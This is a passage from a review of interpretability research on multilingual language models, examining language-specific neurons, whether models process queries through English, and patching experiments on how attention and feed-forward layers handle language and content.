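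Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, used a third method and also found language-specific neurons mainly in the first and last few layers. They ranked neurons by how well their average activity on a text predicted whether it was in a given language. For each language they took the top 1,000 and the bottom 1,000, which are least active when the language is present. In XGLM, a small model, any two languages shared fewer than 5% of these neurons, and Chinese and Japanese shared 27 of 2,000.

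They then held these neurons at their typical values for one language and had the model generate text without a prompt. XGLM's output was in the chosen language 88.3% of the time on average, up from 9.3%. In the smallest Llama-2, the figure rose only from 14.5% to 35.7%. The neurons can therefore influence the output language, but the effect is stronger in some models than in others. Probably no single neuron controls the output language by itself. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found none that did, and describes language-specific neurons as spread throughout the model.

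### Active neurons and necessary neurons

A neuron can be active mainly in Chinese without being needed to understand Chinese. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) tested this on the smallest Llama-2 model with multiple-choice exams. Switching off the neurons LAPE identified as Chinese lowered the Chinese score only slightly, from 34.7% to 34.1%, and switching off those it identified as Vietnamese raised the Vietnamese score by a point. Together with the Everest example, this suggests that LAPE finds neurons that matter more for producing a language than for understanding it.

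Le and Li's own method, CRANE, starts from the model's output and works backwards, dividing the score for a prediction among the neurons that contributed to it. It then selects neurons whose contributions are unusually concentrated in a few texts of one language but not in texts of the others. Switching these off did far more damage:

| Neurons off | English exam | Chinese exam | Vietnamese exam |
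|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| English | 34.8% | 28.0% | 28.1% |
| Chinese | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| Vietnamese | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |

This experiment comes closer to the one missing from Zhao and colleagues' study because it includes English's own neurons. If English were the working language, switching off its neurons should hurt every language, while switching off neurons selected for Vietnamese should hurt mostly Vietnamese. Switching off the English neurons did hurt every language, but switching off the Vietnamese neurons lowered the English score by 10.6 points, almost as much as switching off the English neurons did. The languages seem to depend on one another's neurons, with no special role for English.

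CRANE's neuron selection is not reliable enough to settle the matter. Switching off the neurons it selected for Chinese lowered the Vietnamese score by 3.8 points and the Chinese score by only 1.6, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered the Chinese score by about 3. The exams offer four choices, so guessing scores about 25%, and the Chinese score had little room to fall. Le and Li also switched the neurons off throughout the model, not stage by stage.

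### Shared neurons and the missing English ones

LAPE found only 836 English neurons in the largest Llama-2, compared with roughly 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the other languages. Tang and colleagues suggest that a dominant language needs fewer neurons of its own. The small number could also result from the method, because LAPE excludes any English neurons that the model uses in every language, along with neurons for shared concepts. English does not always have fewer neurons than other languages, since *PolyFact* (2026) used the same method on OLMo-2-7B and found 1,671 English neurons and 86 Chinese ones.

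Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, keep the shared neurons and sort them into types. They give each neuron a score

score = −Σ_k p′_k log p′_k − λ · max_k p_k

whose first part is LAPE's entropy. The second part favours neurons that are very active in at least one language, and λ sets how much this counts. They select the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores. Across ten languages, a neuron is *language-specific* if it is often active in only one, and *language-related* if it is often active in two to nine. *General* neurons are often active in all ten.

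They applied this to two 7-billion-parameter models trained for mathematics in several languages, and counted each type by layer. The counts suggested four stages instead of three:

1. In the first layers, language-specific and language-related neurons are numerous and general ones are few.
2. In the middle layers, general neurons dominate and the other two types almost disappear.
3. In the late layers, the first two types become numerous again and general neurons reach their lowest number.
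4. In the last layer, language-specific neurons become fewer and general neurons reach their highest number.

The fourth stage is new. In Zhao and colleagues' account, the model returns to the language of the query at the end, which gives no reason to expect so many general neurons there. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the cause is vocabulary shared by all languages. Their texts may have made this more visible, since they selected the neurons using solutions to maths problems, and digits look the same in most of the languages they used. The selection was fairly stable. When they repeated it on a second set of maths problems, 81% of the language-specific neurons and 92% of the language-related ones were the same.

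The four stages are based on neuron counts. Zhang and colleagues switched neurons off throughout the model, not in one stage at a time. Switching off a language's specific neurons together with its related neurons, which it shares with some other languages, did more harm than switching off only the specific ones, so a language depends partly on shared neurons. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if both the number and the language were right, so the harm includes answers in the wrong language.

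English was again the exception. It had 46 language-specific and 603 language-related neurons, compared with averages of 613 and 2,006 for the other languages. Switching them off barely affected its score. Zhang and colleagues infer that most of the neurons English uses are active in nearly all languages and so count as general. This is plausible, but it does not show whether those neurons represent English or something common to all ten languages.

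Zhao has since moved away from the claim that models think in English. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, applied a close relative of PLND to 20 models and six languages, and separated the neurons that all six languages need from the rest. Each group made up roughly 0.3% of a model's neurons. They compared the two by the rise in perplexity (ΔPPL) per neuron when they switched each group off:

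importance = (ΔPPL_shared / number of shared neurons) / (ΔPPL_exclusive / number of exclusive neurons)

If removing 100 shared neurons raises perplexity by 50 and removing 200 exclusive ones raises it by 20, the increases per neuron are 0.5 and 0.1, so the importance is 0.5 divided by 0.1, or 5. In early models such as the first Llama, the two groups mattered about equally. In the Qwen-2.5 models of 2024, removing the shared neurons often did several orders of magnitude more damage, in all languages. Chen and colleagues conclude that newer models have a core that isn't specific to any language.

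The experiment shows that such a core exists, but not that it is "beyond any language". English is one of the six languages, so neurons that carry out an English workflow would also count as shared. The "exclusive" group is also mixed, because it contains every neuron that at least one language does not need. A neuron that serves both French and German therefore counts as exclusive to each.

### Damage to shared and separate weights

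Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, drew a similar line between individual weights. They trained six models further on novels in English, Chinese and French, one language at a time, and measured each weight's importance for language L as

I_L(θ) = |θ| · Σ_t | ∂Loss_L / ∂θ^(t) |

This is the size of the weight θ multiplied by the total size of its gradients across the training steps t. Each gradient measures how sensitive the model's error is to that weight at one step. The weights with the highest sum over the three languages formed the core. Weights that ranked much higher in one language than in either of the others were specific to that language. Cui and colleagues then set the top 1% of each group to zero.

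Without the core weights, Qwen2.5-7B stopped working as a language model, and its perplexity rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Its final hidden states also stopped forming separate clusters for the three languages. A measure of cluster separation, which is 1 for perfectly distinct clusters and around 0 for overlapping ones, fell from 0.43 to 0.06. Removing the weights specific to one language did much less damage and left the clusters separate.

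Cui and colleagues also used the models to predict brain activity in 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in their native language. Removing the core weights reduced the correlation between predicted and measured activity by 60%. Removing the weights specific to one language had a smaller effect, which was strongest for native speakers of that language. Removing the English or French weights also affected predictions for speakers of the other language more than for Chinese speakers.

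These results support a combination of shared and language-specific parts, and the brain data provide a test that does not depend on what the model writes. But, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge, the core lesion damages the model so much that almost any measure would worsen. The core score is also a sum across the three languages, so a weight with scores of 9, 0 and 0 ranks above one with 2, 2 and 2, and some "core" weights may belong mainly to one language. Because Cui and colleagues removed the same proportion of weights from every layer, their lesions cannot show whether the early, middle and late layers do different work. Repeating the lesions on one group of layers at a time would test this with a method that, unlike PLND, compares languages before classifying a weight as specific to one.

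## Whether attention reasons and feed-forward layers store knowledge

As part of their MWork workflow, Zhao and colleagues also proposed that attention in the middle layers handles the reasoning, in English, while the feed-forward networks in those layers supply knowledge from several languages. Both parts of this claim build on earlier research on English, but some of that research fits the claim poorly.

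### Feed-forward networks as memories

The idea that feed-forward networks store knowledge owes much to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. In the simple type of network that they studied, the calculation is

FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V

where x is the hidden state, K and V are weight matrices, and f sets negative numbers to zero. Each row of K is a "key" that x may match, and the same row of V is the "value" that the network then adds to its output. If x matches two keys with scores of 2 and −1, the output contains twice the value that belongs to the matching key and nothing from the other.

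Geva and colleagues randomly chose 160 keys in a 16-layer model, found the 25 pieces of training text that best matched each key, and asked graduate students what the texts had in common. The students found at least one pattern for every key. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to surface features, such as text ending in "substitutes", while keys in the upper layers mostly responded to topics, such as television shows. The researchers then applied the output step to the values, much as the logit lens does with hidden states. From layer 11 on, a value's top word matched the word that followed its key's best-matching text up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% by chance.

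Feed-forward networks link patterns in a text to likely next words. One value favoured "each", which was the next word in 68% of the 50 texts that best matched its key. In one of these, bees and wasps "resemble each" other. This is memory in a broad sense, but what is stored is closer to a common phrasing than to a fact about the world. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still calls knowledge retrieval "one interpretation" of the feed-forward network.

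### Attention and reasoning

For the other half of the claim, Zhao and colleagues cite three studies from 2023, including one on multi-step reasoning and one on arithmetic. In *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to recover the steps of a solution from a model's attention weights. They trained GPT-2 to find the kth smallest of 16 numbers, and tested the original LLaMA on logic puzzles and science questions. They scaled the results so that an untrained model would score 0 and a perfect result would be 100.

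In GPT-2, the lower layers attended to the k smallest numbers and the upper layers to the answer. In LLaMA, for puzzles with 24 statements, attention weights predicted each relevant statement's place in the argument fairly well (a score of 80) but barely predicted which statements were relevant (9). LLaMA still answered 86% of these puzzles correctly, so averaged attention weights don't capture everything it does.

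Hou and colleagues also removed some of GPT-2's attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention. Removing the 10% of heads that focused most on numbers of a particular size sharply reduced accuracy, while removing the 40% that focused most on a number's position in the list hardly changed it. GPT-2 needs attention for this task, but the researchers did not remove parts of the feed-forward networks for comparison.

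Research on arithmetic offers evidence against the idea that attention reasons while feed-forward layers store knowledge. In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) patched the outputs of attention and feed-forward networks separately while models answered arithmetic questions. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, attention in layers 11 to 18 and feed-forward networks around layer 20 stood out at the end of the question.

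To separate the roles of attention and the feed-forward networks, the researchers paired questions that had different numbers but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Patching a component from one question into the other should still affect the model's prediction if the component carries the numbers, but should make little difference if it carries the result. With these pairs, the later feed-forward networks' share of the total feed-forward effect, measured on a logarithmic scale, fell from 40.2% to 4.4%, while the pattern for attention hardly changed. Attention therefore seems to bring the numbers to the end of the question, where the feed-forward networks work out the answer. This would mean that feed-forward networks do some reasoning, if arithmetic counts as reasoning.

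Feed-forward layers also seem to recall facts. When Stolfo and colleagues asked GPT-J questions such as which country Paris is the capital of, the main effect came from early feed-forward networks at the position of the subject ("Paris"). The later networks that were important for arithmetic accounted for only 4.2% of the effect.

### What the neuron counts add

Zhao and colleagues extended these ideas to other languages based on their counts of language-specific neurons in Mistral. In the middle layers, these neurons became rarer in attention but not in the feed-forward networks. The steady feed-forward count is weak evidence that those networks store multilingual knowledge, since the neurons specific to French could hold vocabulary instead of facts.

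The drop in the number of neurons detected in attention might have nothing to do with language. For queries and keys, the detection method, PLND, measures how much removing a neuron changes the attention weights, which change very little when attention is already concentrated on one token. If two tokens have match scores of 1 and 0, softmax gives the better match 73% of the weight, and lowering its score by 1 reduces this to 50%. If the scores are 6 and 0, the same change only reduces it from 99.8% to 99.3%. PLND would therefore find few query and key neurons in any layer with sharply focused attention. Comparing the counts with those for English queries would help rule this out.

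### Maths problems with neurons switched off

To test the claim about reasoning, Zhao and colleagues used MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems translated into several languages. The table shows how many points the models gained or lost in English and, on average, in German, French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian:

| Neurons switched off | Vicuna, English | Vicuna, others | Mistral, English | Mistral, others |
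|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, middle layers | −2.0 | −1.0 | −6.8 | −2.3 |
| Language-specific, middle layers | −13.2 | −9.8 | −7.8 | −7.9 |
| Language-specific, early and final layers | −2.3 | −4.9 | −2.0 | −8.2 |
| Language-specific, all except middle attention | −1.4 | −5.4 | +0.2 | −8.0 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that attention does the reasoning. They base this on the last row, where only the attention neurons in the middle layers stay on. English barely changed there, while the other languages lost 5.4 points in Vicuna and 8.0 in Mistral, a wider gap than in any other row.

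But the losses were nearly the same, at 4.9 and 8.2 points, when the middle feed-forward neurons were also left on. Almost all the damage must therefore come from the early and final layers, which MWork associates with understanding and writing. In Mistral, the gap widened only because the English score was 2.2 points higher, a difference of five or six problems.

The table contains some indirect evidence for attention. Switching off both components in the middle layers did a lot of damage in Vicuna. The feed-forward neurons probably contributed little of it, since switching them off made almost no difference when those in the early and final layers were already off, so attention is the likely cause. The evidence is weaker in Mistral, where switching off random neurons in the middle layers lowered the English score almost as much as switching off language-specific ones. The most direct check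 would have been to switch off only the middle layers' language-specific attention neurons, which Zhao and colleagues did not do on this test.

### Why a knowledge test depends on attention

They did run that check on X-CSQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, which they used to test the claim about feed-forward networks:

| Neurons switched off in the middle layers | Vicuna, English | Vicuna, others | Mistral, English | Mistral, others |
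|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, feed-forward | −0.3 | 0.0 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Language-specific, feed-forward | −0.3 | −2.0 | −0.1 | −2.4 |
| Language-specific, attention | −24.1 | −9.2 | −10.1 | −8.6 |

Losing the feed-forward neurons mainly affected the other languages, as MWork predicts. The drops were small but consistent, at 0.4 to 3.6 points in all five languages in both models. Losing the attention neurons did far more damage. Vicuna lost 42% of its English score and 23% of its average score in the other languages, compared with 5% in those languages when it lost the feed-forward neurons. If the test measures knowledge, that knowledge depends much more on attention, which is supposed to handle reasoning, than on the feed-forward layers.

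The test itself may be part of the explanation, because Lin and colleagues (2021) created it to evaluate commonsense *reasoning*. A more general explanation is that a feed-forward network at the end of a question can't use earlier words unless attention has brought information about them there. Damage to attention can therefore make a model fail a knowledge test even if its stored knowledge is intact.

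PLND is also unlikely to find neurons that store particular facts. It selects neurons that matter for every page in a sample of web pages, and a neuron that stored the capital of Thailand would matter for very few of them. The feed-forward neurons in this test probably do something more general, such as recognising common words. The small loss from switching them off is therefore weak evidence of how much knowledge the feed-forward networks store.

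The labels on the attention neurons are no more reliable. Switching off Vicuna's "German" attention neurons in the middle layers lowered its English score by 23.0 points and its German score by only 0.4. These neurons were important for every German document in the sample, but apparently not for answering these questions in German.

Zhao and colleagues' measure of success adds to the problem, because they looked for the component whose loss hurt other languages more than it hurt English. A feed-forward network that stored every fact once, for all languages, would fail this test because its loss would hurt English just as much. The measure can therefore detect a contribution specific to some languages without showing where most knowledge is stored.

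To show that two brain regions have different functions, neurologists look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs speech but not memory and damage to the other does the reverse. The results for Vicuna and Mistral fall well short of that. Damage to attention lowered scores on the knowledge test and probably on the maths test, while damage to the feed-forward networks had little effect on either.

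### How models recall facts in several languages

*How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) traced how three multilingual models recall facts when completing sentences such as "The capital of France is" in English and up to ten other languages. The study used only facts that the models got right. It added noise to the subject ("France"), which made the correct answer less likely, and then restored the original output of attention or the feed-forward networks a few layers at a time to see which layers made the correct answer more likely again.

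Meng and colleagues (2022) found that early feed-forward networks at the subject and late attention at the last token were important in the English model GPT-2. EuroLLM, a model trained on 35 languages, showed the same early effect, but XGLM did not, even in English. In the late layers of both EuroLLM and XGLM, feed-forward networks mattered as well as attention.

Fierro and colleagues also checked which component first produced the answer. They applied the output step to each component's contribution and checked whether the correct word ranked first. In English, attention usually produced the answer, as in GPT-2. In most other languages, the feed-forward networks in XGLM and EuroLLM often produced it when attention had not yet done so. The two components' roles therefore seem to depend partly on the language.

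This could mean that the late feed-forward networks store facts in Russian or Turkish, or that they only translate. If attention delivered the concept of Berlin in a form close to English, the Russian word would not appear at the output step until a feed-forward network had converted it. Fierro and colleagues' patching experiments favour translation, since they indicate that the model represents the subject and the requested relation largely independently of language, while the process that produces the answer is specific to each language.

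Attention seems to be needed for recall in other languages too. Lu and colleagues identified the five attention heads that mattered most for each type of fact in English and switched them off. This substantially reduced accuracy on questions in other languages that the model had previously answered correctly. They describe these heads as English components, but heads used for all languages would give the same result. The most important heads also differed between types of fact, such as the language of a book and the classification of an animal, so recall does not depend on a single general-purpose attention mechanism.

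A model can give a wrong answer even when it has stored the fact. When Llama-2 was asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, its middle layers decoded to "Ottawa", but it answered with the Chinese word for Toronto. Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, attribute many such errors to the late switch into the target language. In their test of 2,619 facts, Llama-2's correct answers in English overlapped by 87% with those in French, but by only 62% with those in Chinese.

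The model's hidden states nevertheless suggest that much of its knowledge is shared across languages. In the middle layers, the states for the same fact in English and another language reached a similarity of about 0.8. From layer 12 on, these states were more alike than those for two facts of the same type with different answers, such as the capitals of Canada and Spain, so the similarity reflects the answer as well as the type of question. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) also cites several studies that found "knowledge neurons" encoding the same concept across languages, which fits shared storage better than separate storage for each language.

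### Attention heads that connect two facts

The most recent evidence comes from *Bridge Routing Heads* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2026), which tested Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B on questions that require two facts. For example, to name the capital of the tennis player Rod Laver's country, the model must first identify Australia before it can answer "Canberra". The questions were in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, and the test included only those for which the model knew both facts and could not guess the answer from an incomplete question.

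Kim and colleagues first patched the outputs of each component from one language into another. For feed-forward networks, the size of the effect changed across layers in nearly the same way for every language pair, with average correlations of 0.99 in Llama and 0.94 in Qwen. For attention, the pattern varied more between pairs. They take this to mean that feed-forward networks store facts common to all languages, while attention routes those facts differently depending on the language. This is almost the reverse of MWork, in which attention works in one language.

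But the result depends on the measure. When the measure was whether a patch raised or lowered the score of the original answer, the correlations were only 0.02 and 0.13 for the feed-forward networks, compared with 0.18 and 0.34 for attention. For the feed-forward networks, the patches changed predictions by similar amounts across languages, but not in similar directions.

Kim and colleagues then searched for attention heads that carry the intermediate fact (Australia) to the final answer. They estimated each head's importance I for three questions: one asking for the intermediate fact, the full question, and one that supplies the intermediate fact and asks only for the last step. They combined the results as

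score = z(I_intermediate) + z(I_full) − z(I_last)

where z puts the three estimates on the same scale. A head with values of 2, 2 and 0 scores 4, while a head that matters equally for all three questions, with values of 2, 2 and 2, scores only 2. Further tests narrowed the selection to heads whose removal made the correct answer less likely.

The general group, which ranked highly in all five languages, had 70 of Llama's 5,120 heads and 42 of Qwen's. Each language-specific group had 8 to 31 heads in Llama and 28 to 87 in Qwen. In Korean, switching off Llama's general heads lowered the typical probability of the correct answer from 49% to 6%, while switching off random heads lowered it to 46% and switching off the Korean-specific heads lowered it to 43%. Qwen relied more on its language-specific heads. Its typical probability of the correct answer fell from 39% to 12% without the general heads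 and to 20% without the Korean-specific ones.

Doubling the output of the general heads instead corrected an average of 45% of Llama's errors and 25% of Qwen's on questions the models had answered correctly in English, compared with 10% and 5% for random heads. But it also made 10% to 13% of previously correct answers wrong. The errors it corrected probably came from a failure to use the intermediate fact, since the models knew both facts separately.

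This is good evidence that models use some of the same attention heads to connect facts in different languages. It doesn't show that those heads work in English, because English was one of the five languages and a head had to matter for all five to be in the general group. The specific groups are less certain. They barely overlapped, but the final filter kept only 8 of 114 Korean candidates in Llama and a stricter version kept one, so the filter is unstable and could make the groups look more separate than they are.

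Kim and colleagues also describe the attention heads as carrying an intermediate fact that the model has already computed, which is a narrower role than reasoning. They did not switch off feed-forward neurons for comparison, so the experiment cannot show how much the feed-forward layers contribute to finding either fact.

### How much of the division survives

The roles of attention and feed-forward layers are better described as moving and transforming information than as reasoning and storing knowledge. Attention brings relevant information to each position from the rest of the text, and feed-forward layers turn it into something else, such as a sum, a related fact or a word in the right language. Reasoning and recall usually each require both components. Even this description may be too simple, since *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, concludes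 that the field still has no unified theory of how models perform such reasoning.

MWork's claims about language have less support. The feed-forward networks contain some neurons that matter more for other languages than for English, but nobody has shown that those neurons hold facts. None of the experiments distinguishes attention that reasons in English from attention that works the same way for every language. A fairer test would switch off equally influential neurons, including some that matter mainly for English, in one component at a time, and measure performance on both arithmetic and simple factual questions.

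## In what order the output language and the content are settled

Switching off neurons shows what a model can't do without them, but it often disrupts much more than the function being tested. Activation patching is less disruptive because it replaces a hidden state with one that the same model computed for another prompt, which the later layers can normally use. Repeating the patch at every layer shows whether the output language or the content is settled first.

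### A concept from one prompt, a language from another

Dumas and colleagues ran this test on single-word translation in Llama-2 7B. Each prompt listed five words with their translations and then gave a sixth word to translate. In one pair of prompts, the first asked for "book" to be translated from German into Italian, and the second asked for "lemon" from French into Chinese. For each of 200 pairs, they copied the hidden state at the last token of the first prompt into the same layer of the second, one layer at a time. They accepted any translation listed in the multilingual dictionary BabelNet, because a concept such as "shop" has several French names.

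| Layer of the copied state | Most likely answer | What the copied state changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese | nothing |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian | the language |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian | the language and the concept |

The fourth combination, "book" in Chinese, did not appear. If the concept had reached the last token before the language did, some layers should have produced it.

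Copying states at the first twelve layers had no effect because the last token, a quotation mark, did not yet hold anything specific to the translation. Dumas and colleagues also copied states from prompts with the same layout but random words in random languages, and the model still answered correctly when they did this at any layer up to 11. Up to that layer, the state seems to mark little more than where the answer goes.

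To get "book" in Chinese, the researchers patched a different position. They copied the state at the last token of the German word for "book" onto the French word for "lemon", from one layer onward. The model then gave the Chinese word for "book" if the patch began at layer 15 or earlier. After that, the prompt's last position had already taken in the concept of "lemon" from the French word, so it was too late to change the state at the word itself. The two experiments therefore give consistent results for when the concept moves.

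The language-only stage is less distinct in other models. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, the probability of the Italian word for "lemon" peaked lower, which suggests that the language and the concept are settled closer together.

### Why averaging a concept over languages helps

The order in which the model settles language and content does not by itself show that concepts are independent of language. Dumas and colleagues considered two explanations. In the first, the model represents the concept separately from language and needs one mechanism per output language to turn it into a word. In the second, every concept is tied to its language, and the model needs a mechanism for each pair of input and output languages, such as German to Italian. Ten languages would require 10 mechanisms in the first case and 90 in the second.

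To choose between them, they averaged the hidden states for one concept over five prompts with different input and output languages, and patched the average into the French-to-Chinese prompt. Suppose each state is the sum of a concept part and a language part, z_C + z_ℓ. The average over k languages is then

(1/k) Σ (z_C + z_ℓ) = z_C + (1/k) Σ z_ℓ

so the concept survives intact while the language parts blur together. For example, if "book" is (5, 3) in German, (5, −1) in Spanish and (5, −2) in Russian, with the concept in the first number, the average is (5, 0). If the concept were tied to the language, the average would be a mixture of incompatible codes and the translation should fail.

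Averaging states from prompts in different language pairs worked better for translation than using a state from a single prompt, both in this model and in five others, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2. Averaging over different example words did not help when the language pair stayed the same, so the gain came from the variety of languages. The averaged states were also useful outside translation. When Dumas and colleagues inserted them into a prompt that asked for a definition, the model's definitions were about as close to the dictionary's as those it gave when prompted directly, or closer.

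One reason for the gain is that languages divide up meanings differently. *When Meanings Meet* repeated the experiment with 256 pairs of concepts in the 1.7-billion-parameter EuroLLM and had native speakers examine the answers. The French word "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". The unpatched model sometimes chose "avocado", but patching in an average over other languages, which use separate words for the two, led it to "attorney". The average also stopped the model from copying the French word "tour" into English instead of writing "tower". Some of the improvement therefore reflects a better choice of word sense or less copying, rather than a greater ability to translate. This weakens the claim that averaging improves translation, but the result still counts against language-bound concepts, because that argument requires only that averaging not ruin translation.

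That case rules out a model in which every pair of languages has its own way of translating a word, but Llama-2 could still be translating through English. If it had turned the German, Spanish and Russian words all into the English "book", their average would also be "book". The case also doesn't show that the hidden states are free of language, because the language-specific parts can be large in each state and still cancel out in the average. The result fits the shared-concept view most directly, but a separable English representation would also produce it.

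In a comparison that bears more on English, *When Meanings Meet* also took concepts from prompts in which EuroLLM copied an English word. English made up as much as half of the model's training data, so if the shared space were English, the states from these prompts should have been the best available. For answers in Russian and Chinese, they worked no better than averages that excluded English, and sometimes worse. The comparison is not quite fair, because the averages covered dozens of language pairs and the English states came from only one. Still, a model can evidently obtain a usable concept without an English prompt.

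### Pairing a translation that works with one that fails

In the word experiments, the copied state carries both a new concept and a new language. *Language Defaults Before Content*, by Qian and Scherrer, separates the two by holding the content fixed. The researchers mainly used FLORES+, a collection of the same sentences in many languages, and looked for sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another. Their main model, Gemma 3 4B, translated 550 sentences into English well from Hindi (at least 0.90 on xCOMET-XL, an automatic measure of quality) but badly from Kashmiri (below 0.50).

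They copied the hidden state at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing prompt, at one layer and only for the first generated token. The two translation directions here have the same target language, so any improvement must come from content. When the targets differ, the patch can also switch the output language. They compared 22 pairs of directions.

A good result from such a patch is ambiguous, because the state could have supplied the meaning of the sentence or just a general instruction such as "write in English". Qian and Scherrer therefore used four kinds of donor state:

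- The *matched* donor comes from the successful translation of the same sentence.
- The *shuffled* donor comes from the successful translation of a different sentence.
- The *mean* donor is the average over all the successful translations, rescaled to the usual length of a hidden state.
- The *mean difference* is the average successful state minus the average failing one. The researchers added it to the failing state, which kept its own content.

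Only the matched donor contains the content of the sentence in question. If it does better than the shuffled donor, the state has supplied content. If all four donors do equally well, the state has supplied something that does not depend on the sentence.

### English first, then content, then other languages

In six of the pairs, the successful direction led into English and the failing one into another language. The table shows how much each donor raised the output's similarity to the correct English translation, measured in chrF++, which compares characters and words on a scale of 0 to 100:

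| Donor | Layer 15 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| Shuffled | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Mean | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Mean difference | 6.7 | 29.4 |

Before layer 15, patching made little difference with any donor. At layer 16 the output switched to English, and a state from the wrong sentence worked as well as one from the right sentence. Some of the gain comes from writing in English at all, since any two English sentences share letters and common words. The patch also changed only the last position, so later layers could still read the sentence to be translated from its own tokens. The mean difference also worked, which suggests that a single direction in the hidden states is enough to cause the switch.

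Content followed one layer later, at layer 17. In the seven pairs with a shared target language, the matched donor did only 0.43 points better than the shuffled one at layer 16. At layer 17 the gap grew to 4.43 points, and patching from the shuffled donor made the translations worse than not patching, which should happen only if the patched state carries content from the wrong sentence.

Qian and Scherrer found the same layer in a multiple-choice reading test, using questions that Gemma answered correctly in one language and incorrectly in another. With the matched donor, accuracy rose from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17. With the shuffled and mean donors, it stayed at about 0.25, which is chance. This is strong evidence for when the answer becomes available at the last token. But the model answered with a letter from A to D, so the test cannot show whether the output language was settled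 before the answer.

When the successful direction of patching led into a language other than English, the switch usually came at layers 22 to 24, and patching often failed. At best, it switched 44% of outputs from Khmer to Chinese, 12% from Nynorsk to Swedish and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian, compared with 68% to 94% for switches into English. The usual layer for each pair is calculated only from outputs that switched, so for closely related languages it is based on only a few cases. Still, the timing matches the late rise of Cyrillic and Chinese characters in the logit lens.

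The order was the same in two other models:

| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Specific other language | 24 | 28 | 24 |
| Matched minus shuffled, at the switch to English | −0.02 | +0.95 | +0.74 |
| Matched minus shuffled, at the content layer | +4.43 | +3.63 | +2.06 |

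The long gap before the specific language appears is easier to trust than the one-layer gap between English and content. In Llama, the switch to English happened gradually over layers 10 to 13, and the right sentence already gave a small but reliable advantage at the switch, so the two stages overlap there even if English comes first.

Failures in ordinary use also suggest that models choose the output language late. Nie, Schmid and Schuetze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, studied cases where Llama-3 8B replied in the wrong language. With the tuned lens, they found mostly English tokens in the early and middle layers, whatever the language. Tokens of the target language overtook English in the last few layers when the model replied in the correct language, but English stayed ahead when it did not.

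This is in tension with the word experiment, in which Llama-2 settled on Italian before the concept. The type of language may explain the difference. Qian and Scherrer found that widely used languages in the Latin alphabet switched early, together with English. Italian presumably belongs to that group, but they did not test it, so this explanation is a guess.

### An English default without an English translation

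On their own, Qian and Scherrer's patches suggest that the model's state at layer 16 already encodes whether to write in English, and that later layers determine which other language to use. If the successful and failing prompts had both carried the same push towards English at that layer, exchanging their states would have changed nothing, so the states must already have differed in whether English was the target. Qian and Scherrer describe this first stage slightly differently, as a default to English.

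Removing parts of the model gives better evidence for a default. Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, studied the translation of whole sentences between English and ten other languages. They gave models of up to 27 billion parameters example translations that were either correct but in a mixture of languages, or in the right language but unrelated to the original sentences. They then restored the normal output of one attention head at a time to see which heads made the correct next word more likely again.

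Fewer than 1% of the attention heads made a marked difference, and those that restored the language were mostly different from those that restored the meaning. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the top 5% of each kind had a Jaccard overlap of 0.13, meaning that 13% of the heads on either list were on both. Lasnier and colleagues then switched off the top 1% of language heads. When translating out of English, the model could no longer keep to the target language and mixed several languages within a sentence. When translating into English, it still wrote in English, though the translations were worse, which suggests that English is its default output language.

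This default is not the internal translation that the English-workflow view describes, which would require the model to represent the query's content in English. At layer 16 of Gemma, the last token's state pushes the output towards English equally well whether it comes from the right sentence or the wrong one, so it cannot be an English draft of the answer. The default may also explain part of what the logit lens finds. Some of the English words that the lens decodes from the last token could reflect a general tendency to write English instead of an English version of the content. That explanation would fit the function words in the Norwegian prompts, but not easily "flower", a content word that Wendler and colleagues decoded.

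A weaker form of the English-workflow view remains possible, because the experiment did not patch the sentence's own token positions. The model could have converted the sentence into English at those positions in earlier layers and passed it on at layer 17. But the experiment does show that English at the last token does not imply that the model translated the query.

The results fit the shared-concept view somewhat better, since language and meaning behave as separate components. Lasnier and colleagues applied the output step to the average output of their strongest heads in a smaller Gemma model. The language head for French gave tokens such as "French" and "Québec". The meaning head gave tokens from many scripts, with no preference for English, and its average output for one language pair could be reused for another with little loss. But an average over many sentences no longer contains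 the content of any of them. It probably represents the task of preserving meaning, so it provides little evidence about how the model represents that meaning.

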